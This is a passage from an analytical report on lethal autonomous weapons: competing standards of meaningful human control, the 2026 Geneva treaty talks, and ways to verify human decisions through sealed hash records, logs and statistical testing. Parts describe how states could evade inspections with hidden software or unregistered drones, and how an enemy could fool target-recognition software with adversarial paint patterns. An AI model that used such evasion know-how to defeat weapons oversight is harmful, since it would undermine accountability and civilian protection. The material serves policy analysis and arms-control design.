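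Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single standard of human control should be sought for all weapons. In their view, control has three purposes: to prevent unlawful attacks when the machine fails, to keep someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. They would use "if-then" rules to match these conditions to levels of control on a five-level scale adapted from Sharkey.

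By default, a human would have to choose the target (level one or two), but states could agree on exceptions. Level three, where the program selects a target and a human approves it, might be enough if humans had already chosen the target during planning, or if a human confirmed that there were no civilians in a well-understood area. Level four, where a human supervises and can veto an attack, might be acceptable for weapons such as Phalanx that defend ships or bases. Level five, where no human is involved after activation, would never be acceptable. Weapons would need more human control if they could loiter, learn or swarm, because these abilities make them less predictable.

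This proposal is much easier to apply than the philosophical conditions, because an inspector can check whether a human approved the target. But approval can become a formality, as automation bias and the pressure in Gaza suggest. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also want training and machines that can explain their suggestions.

### Authorising an attack in advance

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that human judgement need not take place during the attack. Some machines act too fast for a person to follow, and others do so little for so long that nobody can stay attentive. Devitt would have commanders command the machine without controlling it from moment to moment, by deciding beforehand which actions to authorise and which to rule out, and recording this in an "advance control directive". They would prepare by rehearsing with the system in simulation, slowing down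 fast events and speeding up slow ones until a person could follow them.

The model is the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. The directive carries more weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them repeatedly with doctors. Similarly, a commander who signs after receiving partial or misleading information has not decided freely and, in Devitt's view, should not bear full responsibility for what follows.

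Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. She hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, since a commander can limit their functions and they cannot change their minds. But the setting can still change, and war is at least as unpredictable as illness. When a medical directive doesn't fit the situation, a relative or doctor can interpret it, but nobody can do this for a drone without a radio link. Patients also sign directives about their own bodies, whereas the people a drone may kill have not agreed to its use.

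An advance directive would still be useful evidence of what the commander knew, which risks he or she accepted, and what the machine was supposed to do. It would help close the practical responsibility gap, even if it did nothing for the victim's dignity.

### One launch, seven verdicts

Suppose an officer sends a drone to search five kilometres of road for up to 30 minutes and attack the first ammunition lorry it recognises. Surveillance an hour before launch showed only army traffic, though farmers sometimes use the road. The officer has read test results showing that the software mistakes one in twenty covered farm lorries for an ammunition lorry. Six weeks before launch, after rehearsing such missions in simulation, the officer signed a directive that restricts the drone to the road and requires it to break off if it detects anyone on foot within 50 metres of the target. Jamming will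 cut the radio link soon after launch, so nobody will be able to recall the drone.

| Standard | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's responsibility gap | No gap | The drone has no reasons of its own, so the officer answers for it as for a stray shell |
| The dignity argument | Wrong | Nobody decides that this particular driver should die |
| Miller | Unacceptable, though people are responsible for it | No human can override the attack |
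| Roff and Moyes | Unclear | The automatic break-off may or may not count as timely intervention |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Tracing satisfied, tracking doubtful | The officer understands the weakness, but the software confuses some farm lorries with its targets |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Not under meaningful human control | The drone operates at level five |
| Devitt | Possibly acceptable | The officer rehearsed the mission and set informed limits, if they still suit the road |

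Small changes to the case would alter some of these verdicts. If soldiers close the road to farmers, the drone comes much closer to satisfying the tracking condition, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to change the surroundings instead of the machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still reject the launch. If the link survives and an operator has the time and information to stop the attack, Miller might accept the attack, but Amoroso and Tamburrini would not, since they allow humans to only supervise in defence. If the officer never read the test results, it is doubtful that the tracing condition is met, and an advance directive loses much of its authority.

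Miller's position is the hardest to reconcile with battlefield conditions. He finds it difficult to see why anyone would design a weapon without a human override when they could include one. Jamming is a reason, since the override may need a radio link that the enemy has cut. This doesn't make it right to launch such a weapon, but it means that a ban would have a military disadvantage, which its supporters need to justify.

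### Whether the phrase can bind anyone

With so many possible verdicts, a government could endorse meaningful human control and then launch almost any weapon. In a 2018 paper that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, China complained that concepts of this kind were "rather general and should be further elaborated and clarified". Devitt calls the word "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous, and notes that some might ask why "control" isn't enough. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, sets out to resolve an ambiguity in the philosophical theories so that designers can apply the idea more easily.

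Supporters answer that the vagueness is partly deliberate. Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to define the required control together. Amoroso and Tamburrini refer to the phrase's "constructive ambiguity", which lets governments discuss what humans must do even if they disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. This is a good argument for starting negotiations with the phrase, but a weaker one for putting it into a draft treaty without further detail.

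Vague legal terms can still be binding. Attackers must already take "feasible" precautions and avoid "excessive" civilian harm, and neither term has a numerical threshold. But armies have had decades to explain these terms in their manuals, and courts have applied them to particular attacks. Nobody has yet done this for meaningful human control. Until states add rules such as those of Amoroso and Tamburrini, the officer who sent the drone down the road could defend the launch by citing the advance directive, and a critic could condemn it by citing the missing link.

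## The Geneva talks on a treaty

States have been trying to agree on rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. In September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a text setting out what an agreement could contain. In November the convention's parties gave the experts two more years, without settling whether the result will be legally binding.

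### A convention that any party can block

The convention is a framework whose rules are in five protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon or hazard. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out.

A state that wants no new rules has an obvious reason to like this arrangement. In September Russia called the convention the best possible platform and said moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. But Britain also considers the convention uniquely suited to the work. The United States, Russia and China all belong to it, and a treaty without them would not cover many of the most advanced weapons.

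The parties set up the expert group in 2016, after earlier informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let governments help write the text without accepting that it would become a treaty. The group then met formally for 30 days over three years, working from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks.

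### One word in the definition

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. By September 2026, the wording had changed from "can" to "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, before the group adopted the definition, the chair read into the record his understanding that it does not depend on a system's primary function or on what its designers built it for. The group had considered proposals to define the weapons in those terms but had not adopted them.

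This choice determines whether the rules would apply to air defences that armies already own. Patriot is hard to classify because it also has a mode in which it fires only with the crew's approval. The table compares the chosen wording with three alternatives.

| The definition covers a weapon that ... | Patriot, while its crew approve each shot | Phalanx in automatic mode | A drone able to choose, used only on marked targets |
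|---|---|---|---|
| *is capable of* attacking a target without intervention | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| *is used for* attacking a target without intervention | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| has this as its *primary function* | Arguable | Covered | Arguable |
| is capable of attacking a *person* without intervention | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Depends on the target profile |

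A weapon covered by the text is subject to the rest of its provisions, including the requirements on human judgment, but is not banned by coverage alone. Still, a navy that has relied on Phalanx for decades may not want to defend it under a new treaty. A narrower word, however, would let an army exempt a drone by describing its autonomous setting as secondary.

*Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report on the previous year's session, describes delegations still disputing the word "lethal", which could exclude a weapon that destroys only radars. In 2026 the chair read the definition as covering any system with the described capability. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes a similar worry about "identify", which the chair had put back beside "select and engage". A government could argue that a weapon with a crude sensor reacts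 to objects without identifying them, and so falls outside the rules.

The definition also contains an exception for a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined this group themselves, as with a particular formation. A category of targets within which the weapon makes its own choice does not qualify. The American directive draws almost the same distinction, so a Brimstone salvo against one line of tanks would qualify under both.

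However, the exception does not fit easily with the word "capable", which describes the weapon, because whether an officer has picked out a formation depends on the attack. If the same missile can be used with or without an officer making that choice, a lawyer could argue that it is always covered, or that it is exempt when an officer has made the choice. The chair said that people should read the two sentences "together and consistently", which leaves later negotiators to settle that argument.

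### What the text would forbid and require

The July draft prohibited using autonomous weapons if attackers cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law of armed conflict requires. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called this clause essential because it puts the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practical terms. The clause would require the unit that reportedly launched drones near Chasiv Yar to explain how it knew what they might hit. It would not forbid the launch merely because nobody could recall the drones.

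The central clause on delegation required human judgement and control, with four more specific measures. Governments had argued for years over when a human must exercise that control. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked them whether a human always had to exercise it during target selection and attack, or could sometimes do so beforehand. On the last day of the 2026 session, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", and not to require constant direct control.

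If other governments read the clause in the same way, a human must set the limits of an attack but can hand over the choice of target to the weapon at launch. A change in word order may make this easier. In its August paper on the July draft, the ICRC described a requirement for "human judgement and control". When the chair presented the adopted text in September, he spoke of "control and human judgment", as Türkiye had. If the change is deliberate, only the judgement clearly has to be human, and a geographic boundary in the software might count as control.

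Earlier drafts would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, but the July draft dropped this limit. The ICRC asked for it to be restored because, for example, a civilian bus that an army temporarily uses to carry soldiers may be back in civilian service by the time a weapon finds it.

The limits on area and duration go back to the experts' 2023 report, which asked states, when necessary, to limit the types of targets and the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. The chair described part of the section on the human role as essentially the 2023 language with clarifications, according to a transcript of the 3 September meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The 2023 language contains no figures, so a minute over a car park and a day over a province would both count as limits.

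The July draft also required the weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats got "predictable" and "reliable" removed during nearly 15 hours of revisions on the final day. The chair later described a looser requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Under that requirement, a commander could launch a weapon knowing it was unreliable, though the ban on indiscriminate attacks would still apply.

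The same delegations reportedly removed a provision for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. How much this matters depends on what "review" would have meant. If a human had to review every individual object, the provision would have outlawed Phalanx, whose operators have no time to do so. If approving a target profile in advance was enough, most armies would already have complied. The provision could have made the most difference to lists like Lavender's, where officers had time to review the targets, but a 20-second review might have satisfied it.

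The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed meeting and on documents it had seen. Austria's public complaint broadly supports the Post's account. A week later, Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that the result was well below its expectations.

The chair himself had already made one large cut, deleting a paragraph that dealt with manufacture, among other things. He did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Türkiye took a similar view of the paragraphs that contain "must". It accepted them only as statements of existing duties, which apply to each state only as far as its own obligations go. On that reading, a state could endorse the entire text without changing anything it does.

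### Why a blinding laser was easier

The task was simpler for the convention's protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995. The protocol forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It does not forbid rangefinders, which may also damage eyes but are designed to measure distance. Negotiators could identify the forbidden weapon, and an army could comply by not buying it.

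Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich, explains in *Stepping Back from the Brink* (2020) why autonomy is hard to regulate. Autonomy is a function that many weapons can have, rather than a type of weapon, so a treaty has to describe what people must do when they use force, and diplomats had no established language for that. Sauer also thinks autonomy is hard to give up because of its military value. Few armies had much use for blinding lasers, but a drone that can finish an attack despite jamming may be very useful. He still concludes that regulation is feasible.

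CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point about the American definition, which it calls functional rather than physical because it depends on the human's role. Inspecting the weapon cannot reveal some facts about that role, such as whether an officer had seen the lorries at the crossroads or only expected them. A treaty that depends on such facts has to regulate what an officer knows and when.

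The laser protocol's design-based test would not work well here. A manufacturer could honestly say that it designed a drone for operators to control, even if the drone had a second setting that let it attack without them. The experts therefore had good reason to prefer "is capable of". But that wording covers a great many weapons, most of which nobody wants to ban, so the clause on human control has to determine which ones are prohibited.

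The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people comes closer to a rule about an object. It would prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase also used in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people. Engineers can check a program for a class called "person", as Anthropic did in the Russian swarm design. But they can also add one later by replacing a file, so even this rule would be less stable than a ban on hardware.

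### The week in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording as it changed over the last two days:

| When | What the parties would do |
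|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate", a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
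| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of this account comes from closed meetings and corridor conversations. Other reports describe the same outcome. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the final document gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028, and that once the drafting is finished, states will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

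The word "elaborate" may matter less than the campaigners fear. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later this led to a binding treaty. The Geneva mandate, however, specifies only an instrument, not a convention. Dropping the word "protocol" also gives any party a second chance to use its veto, since it can block the text in 2028 or accept the text and block its legal force.

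Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the result "a significant step forward" in a government release that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The talks also missed the deadline of UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who in 2023 urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, according to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs.

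### Reasons for and against a binding rule

Supporters of a protocol argue that governments did not write the laws of war with automated target selection in mind. Austria adds that without common rules each country will interpret the law differently, and that these differences could undermine it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that either supported a binding instrument or were only open to negotiating one. The count may include states that could not vote in the convention. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, of which 66 were parties to the convention.

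Russia holds that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that nobody has made a convincing case for additional restrictions. It expects such weapons to reduce harm. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. Russia is right that existing law applies, but the disagreement over verifying a target at launch shows that how it applies is unsettled. If each state decides what control means, two armies can follow opposite practices and both claim to comply.

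The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Governments can agree on such norms quickly and revise them as the technology changes, and a country may promise more if the promise is not enforceable. FIIA argues that the great powers are avoiding restrictions because they are competing for military advantage and status. Both explanations may be true, but neither accounts for the reported removal of "reliable" from a text that was not binding. The most likely reason is that the American and Russian delegations expected the text to become the starting point for an agreement that might be binding.

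The ICRC thinks the experts' text is enough to start negotiations, but it wants to add a ban on targeting people and a rule restricting the weapons to military objects. It warns that wounded and surrendering soldiers would be in danger and that police forces could acquire weapons made for war. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary, and matching someone to a target profile cannot establish that force is necessary. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire the weapons.

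China has committed itself to less, welcoming the experts' report and asking for a "mutually acceptable mandate". The United States and Russia are not the only obstacles to a treaty. Türkiye joined the consensus but maintained that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

### A rule without complete verification

A rule on human control could be useful even without inspections. Opponents can object that the rule is pointless if nobody can check it, since the evidence may be a software setting, but much of the law of war has never had inspectors, including the blinding laser protocol and the rule against killing soldiers who surrender. Armies put such rules in their manuals, train officers to follow them and ask lawyers to review new weapons. Soldiers who see a violation can then recognize it, and some of them speak out, as the Israeli officers did about Lavender.

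Militaries also have their own reasons to keep control, since a drone that attacks whatever it finds is a danger to the soldiers who launched it. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force withdrew their authority to fire, though no treaty required it to. It was also reluctant to field LOCAAS, a tank-hunting munition that it could not have controlled at all times.

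The argument can be put as an inequality. Let g be the military gain from breaking the rule, r the harm that an uncontrolled weapon would do to its own side, p the chance that others find out, and c the cost if they do. A government that weighs only these has reason to comply if

g < r + p × c

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the gain from breaking the rule is 10, the harm to the government's own side is 4 and the loss from exposure is 40. The government complies if the chance of exposure is above 15 percent, so verification can be far from complete. If jamming makes autonomous drones much more valuable and the gain rises to 30, the chance must exceed 65 percent. Governments can therefore comply with a modest rule in peacetime but break it in the kind of war they wrote it for.

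Self-interest gives an army a reason to avoid hitting its own troops, and perhaps to avoid starting a war by accident, but it does little to protect a farmer on enemy territory. The army's compliance there depends mostly on c, which is small unless allies, courts or voters care about the violation. An agreed rule can raise c, because a government is easier to condemn for breaking a promise than for interpreting "feasible" loosely.

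### The General Assembly and a treaty elsewhere

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote. On 1 December 2025 it adopted one on these weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The resolution called on the convention's parties to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), which described the draft. It cannot oblige them to do so, and November's outcome shows that a large majority in New York has little effect in Geneva, where decisions require consensus.

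Some campaigners now want to move the talks outside the convention. Within hours of the conference's end, the Future of Life Institute, a US-based campaign group, declared that "we must take the issue elsewhere" (*Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026), and Løvold reached the same conclusion. The reports of the conference mention no government that has offered to host such talks, and the two-year mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait.

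States have negotiated weapons bans outside the convention before. Canada and other willing states did so for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, after the convention failed to produce a ban, and a group led by Norway did so for cluster munitions in 2008. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ICRC's prohibitions from the start, because no opponent could veto them. The United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out, as they did from both earlier treaties.

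The mine ban influenced even countries that never signed it. The United States brought its policy close to the treaty's terms, except on the Korean peninsula, and had hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. But in late 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty.

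## How delegation could be inspected, tested and recorded

An inspector can recognise an anti-personnel mine, count a stockpile and watch soldiers destroy it. Inspectors under a treaty on autonomous weapons would have a harder job, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that attacks by itself can have identical hardware. The difference can be a single condition in the code, or a setting that a soldier changes in the field.

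### What an inspector can see

Arms control has mostly dealt with things that can be counted or measured. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, states exchanged photographs of their tanks, along with each type's gun calibre and weight. A missile usually needs more fuel and a larger body to exceed a treaty's range limit, but a drone may start choosing its own targets without any new parts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a similar contrast with nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Researchers cannot yet interpret a neural network well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

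Inspectors could have checked a ban on all armed drones fairly easily by looking for bomb bays, mounting points and machine guns. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it too late for such a ban because around 40 countries have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

Inspectors could read the software, but armies would almost certainly refuse to let them, because an enemy could learn from it which features the weapon looks for, and so how to hide from it or fool it. Manufacturers also closely guard their commercial secrets, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains. Even if a state did open its code, this would prove little, since the state could load a different version the next day.

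### A sealed record of each attack

In 2013 two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones, provided that a human selects each target and orders each attack. A state would have to be able to prove this afterwards. The scheme has six steps:

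1. The commander and the operator each carry a physical key with an identity code. The weapon does not work without these keys.
2. The control console saves the video and data on the operator's screen, a second video of the operator's hands on the controls, and every command. The state keeps this record.
3. A "glass box" at the console stores a short code computed from the record, together with the time of the attack command. Its hardware and software are open, so all parties can know how it works.
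4. The console sends the code and the time over the radio link to another glass box on the weapon. This box also detects the shot and stores its time.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and download the codes.
6. If somebody later questions an attack, the organisation asks the state for the record, computes the code again and compares the two.

The short code is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length, and changing a single bit of the file changes the code. With a common 256-bit function, the chance that an altered video would match the original code by luck is about 1 in 10^77. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the code.

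The two boxes also let inspectors check the order of events. A command that the console sealed at 14:03:10 could have caused a shot at 14:03:12, but not one at 14:03:08. A console code stored on the weapon shows that the two were in contact.

Gubrud and Altmann would let the organisation request a record when it had enough evidence to suspect an illegal autonomous attack. In Altmann's later version, it could also request records of attacks picked at random, and it would wait until a record no longer mattered to the fighting, which would take some months but not much longer than a year. A journalist or a victim's family would have to persuade the organisation to make a request. Altmann leaves open whether states would show such records to the public.

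The state keeps its videos and technical data, and the organisation holds only hashes and time stamps. Gubrud and Altmann expect that anyone who stole the database would get "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the time stamps could reveal when and how often a console had attacked, so armies would probably want to delay the downloads.

The ban would exempt some air defences, including guns that protect a ship from missiles, as long as a human supervised them and they never attacked people. Where a human had time to react, the weapon would have to hold its fire until the danger required an automatic response. Altmann adds that somebody still has to work out how to include such defences in the record-keeping.

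### Hidden software, destroyed weapons and careless approvals

Suppose a state shows inspectors drones that wait for approval before firing, but keeps a second version of the software that does not wait. The scheme detects nothing until the state uses the second version. If a registered drone fires using that version, the box on the drone records a shot with no matching command. The state could avoid creating this evidence by loading the software onto drones it never registered. Investigators would then have to start from a crater and some fragments and ask the state for the matching record, and the state might reply that the weapon was not its own.

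Random checks work better against a state that breaks the rule with registered weapons. If 2 percent of its records show no human decision, and the organisation examines 150 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one such record is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95 percent.

Gubrud and Altmann also argue that a state could not easily hide the large development and testing programmes that powerful autonomous weapons require. This is plausible for swarms that attack warships but less convincing for small drones. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. Hobbyists have built paintball guns that select targets automatically.

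A loitering munition destroys its glass box when it hits the target. Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station then compute and store both codes. This preserves the evidence but loses much of the independent check, because both codes now come from equipment at one end. It also requires a working link just when jamming is most likely to have cut it. If an operator marks a target and the link fails before the drone hits it, the station could at least seal the marking. If enemy shelling later destroys the station's records, a code that inspectors have already downloaded proves that a record existed, but nobody can recover the record from it.

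Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. That is reasonable for a large drone that flies many missions. For drones that cost a few hundred dollars and fly once, a sealed box on each would be a serious expense, and most of the boxes would be lost before an inspector saw them. Putting boxes only in the control stations would be cheaper but would provide the weaker check.

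The scheme works least well against an operator who approves without looking. An officer who approved a name after 20 seconds, as officers described doing in Gaza, would produce a genuine record with a valid seal. The record would still show what was on the screen and for how long, and many records together could show whether the officer was catching errors. Suppose that one in ten of the targets a program proposes is wrong, the rate the Israeli army reportedly found when it checked Lavender. The chance that 50 proposals in a row are all correct is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. An investigator who finds 50 approvals and no refusals can therefore be fairly sure the officer is missing errors, even without knowing which approvals were wrong.

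Gubrud and Altmann would also require the commander to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", or hold fire. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 would have failed this standard, because they had little more than a computer's symbol and an unanswered radio query. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends a minimum decision time, set by law, for lethal autonomous attacks. A minimum would stop the quickest approvals, but an operator could still let the time pass without examining the target.

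*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends changes to the system around the operator. Staff should be able to reject a model's output without disrupting their work, and to see which model version, data and rules produced it. Doubtful cases should go automatically to a more senior reviewer. The paper also says that a model's output should never trigger force directly, which would rule out autonomous weapons. An army that uses target lists could still adopt the other changes.

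### Logs, chips and wreckage

A hash can show that a record has been changed, but not that one has been deleted. Engineers therefore chain the entries by including in each one the hash of the entry before it, so that a missing entry breaks the chain. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which deals with records of civilian AI decisions, treats tamper-evident logging as established technology. It concentrates on whether a record survives a failure after the system has confirmed saving it. Weapons also need records that survive failures, because a drone that fires before saving its records may lose those of the attacks that went wrong.

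*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that armed forces register each autonomous system together with the state of its AI model, and tie the legal review to that state. If the register held a hash of the software, an inspector with access to a drone could check that it was running the approved version without reading the code. The inspector would still not know what the approved version does, or what software soldiers will load later. The paper leaves applying its scheme to lethal autonomous weapons for later work.

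Hardware could in theory prevent such a change. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor, sealed in with an AI chip, that could prove what the chip has done or block forbidden uses. The paper is mainly about data centres and calls applying the idea to military systems "still quite speculative". A state can stop the reports at any moment if the processor only reports, and an army may replace a chip that blocks forbidden uses with an unrestricted one when war begins. Diplomats would also have to turn their rules into checks a processor can run, which is difficult because a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs.

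Data centres are easier to inspect than drones, partly because they stay in one place, while an army spreads its drones along a front and loses thousands of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres as possible today but labour-intensive. The most demanding checks, which include destroying sample chips to examine them and monitoring continuously for deception, are not yet feasible.

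Those losses give investigators wreckage to examine. Kallenborn recommends looking for flight logs, images and radio receivers in downed drones, and watching for reactions too fast for a human or swarms too large for humans to operate. A drone that can't receive remote input may simply be flying to stored coordinates, so this is weaker evidence of autonomy than he claims. He also puts too much weight on the absence of an AI chip as evidence against autonomy, since most existing autonomous weapons use simple rules and don't need one. Code is better evidence when investigators can read it. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they could in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, but encryption or a self-destruct charge can prevent this.

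An army can also keep records for its own use without any treaty. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* in the US Senate. It would require autonomous weapons, "to the maximum extent practicable", to record target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions well enough for a later review. It would also set up a store of incident reports modelled on aviation safety. The reports would cover near misses and cases where a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent but never attacked it. Near misses are valuable because they reveal faults before anyone dies and usually outnumber accidents. Congress would receive classified briefings, so outsiders would learn little.

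Altmann sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle to international checks. Uppsala University (2026) found that states built the most durable verification regimes when undetected cheating could threaten their survival and they had no other way to discover it. Few governments seem to see that level of danger in drones that select their own targets.

### Reliability and predictability

Testing can begin long before an attack and needs no foreign inspectors. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes two properties a tester might want to establish. Reliability measures how often a system fails. Predictability is knowledge of what the system will do in a particular situation and what effects it will have.

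A munition such as Harpy may reliably detect the right signal and dive on it every time, yet its user cannot predict which radar it will hit. A missile aimed at one known bunker may be less reliable, with a fuse that fails one time in five, but its effects are predictable if it explodes.

Tests on a range mostly measure a weapon's reliability. To predict the effects of an attack, a commander also needs to know the surroundings, which change after the test and sometimes after launch.

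### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose testers show a weapon n civilian lorries, one at a time, and it never mistakes one for a target. The error rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the highest error rate that remains reasonably consistent with the result:

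(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 3,000 trials without an error, testers can state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A weapon with a higher error rate would have made at least one mistake in more than 95 percent of such test series. If one error occurs, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to establish the same bound.

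The approximation is poor for very small tests, but the exact formula still works. The Ukrainian trials of drones with AI guidance allowed at most three attempts each. Three hits out of three would show only that the failure rate was below 63 percent.

Even at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a drone that examines 200 civilian vehicles during a search would have an 18 percent chance of flagging at least one of them. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require an error rate of about 1 in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 trials without an error to establish.

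The bound also depends on how many of the trials are independent. If testers film ten lorries 300 times each, they have 3,000 pictures, but the errors may depend mostly on the lorry. In the worst case they have only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26 percent.

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the test. Suppose that 2,900 of the 3,000 trials took place in clear weather and 100 in fog, all without error. The bound for fog alone is 3 percent, thirty times the overall bound of 1 in 1,000, so a commander who launches in fog cannot rely on the overall figure.

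The ICRC notes that testers cannot try every possible input to an autonomous weapon system, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have tested. Simulations allow far more trials, but someone must then test whether the simulation is accurate. Live trials are slow. At one every ten minutes for eight hours a day, 3,000 trials take about nine weeks without a day off. SIPRI (2015) saw the cost of such testing as a strong reason for states to cooperate and share information.

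### Software updates and an adapting enemy

The 3,000 trials tested one version of the software. When engineers retrain it to recognise a new type of tank, they may also change how it classifies farm lorries, so the old result no longer bounds the error rate. If an army updates its drones every week and can run only 500 live trials in that time, it can never show that the current version's error rate is below about 0.6 percent.

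Engineers can replay old recordings through the new version in a few hours, which catches many new faults. But if they keep adjusting the software until it passes, the recordings are no longer a fair test of it. Recordings also cannot show what the drone would have seen if the new version had steered it differently. A weapon that keeps learning after deployment is even harder to test, because its software may change during the mission. The US Senate bill would require retesting after any significant software update or change in the operational environment.

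The formula works only if the cases in the field resemble a random draw from the cases in the test, but an enemy looks for cases that fail. Suppose one paint pattern in 5,000 makes the software mistake a bus for an army lorry. Testers who try 3,000 random patterns have a 55 percent chance of missing every pattern that causes the mistake. An enemy who finds one can paint it on every bus. The error rate for those buses might then be close to 100 percent, though the software and the original test result are unchanged.

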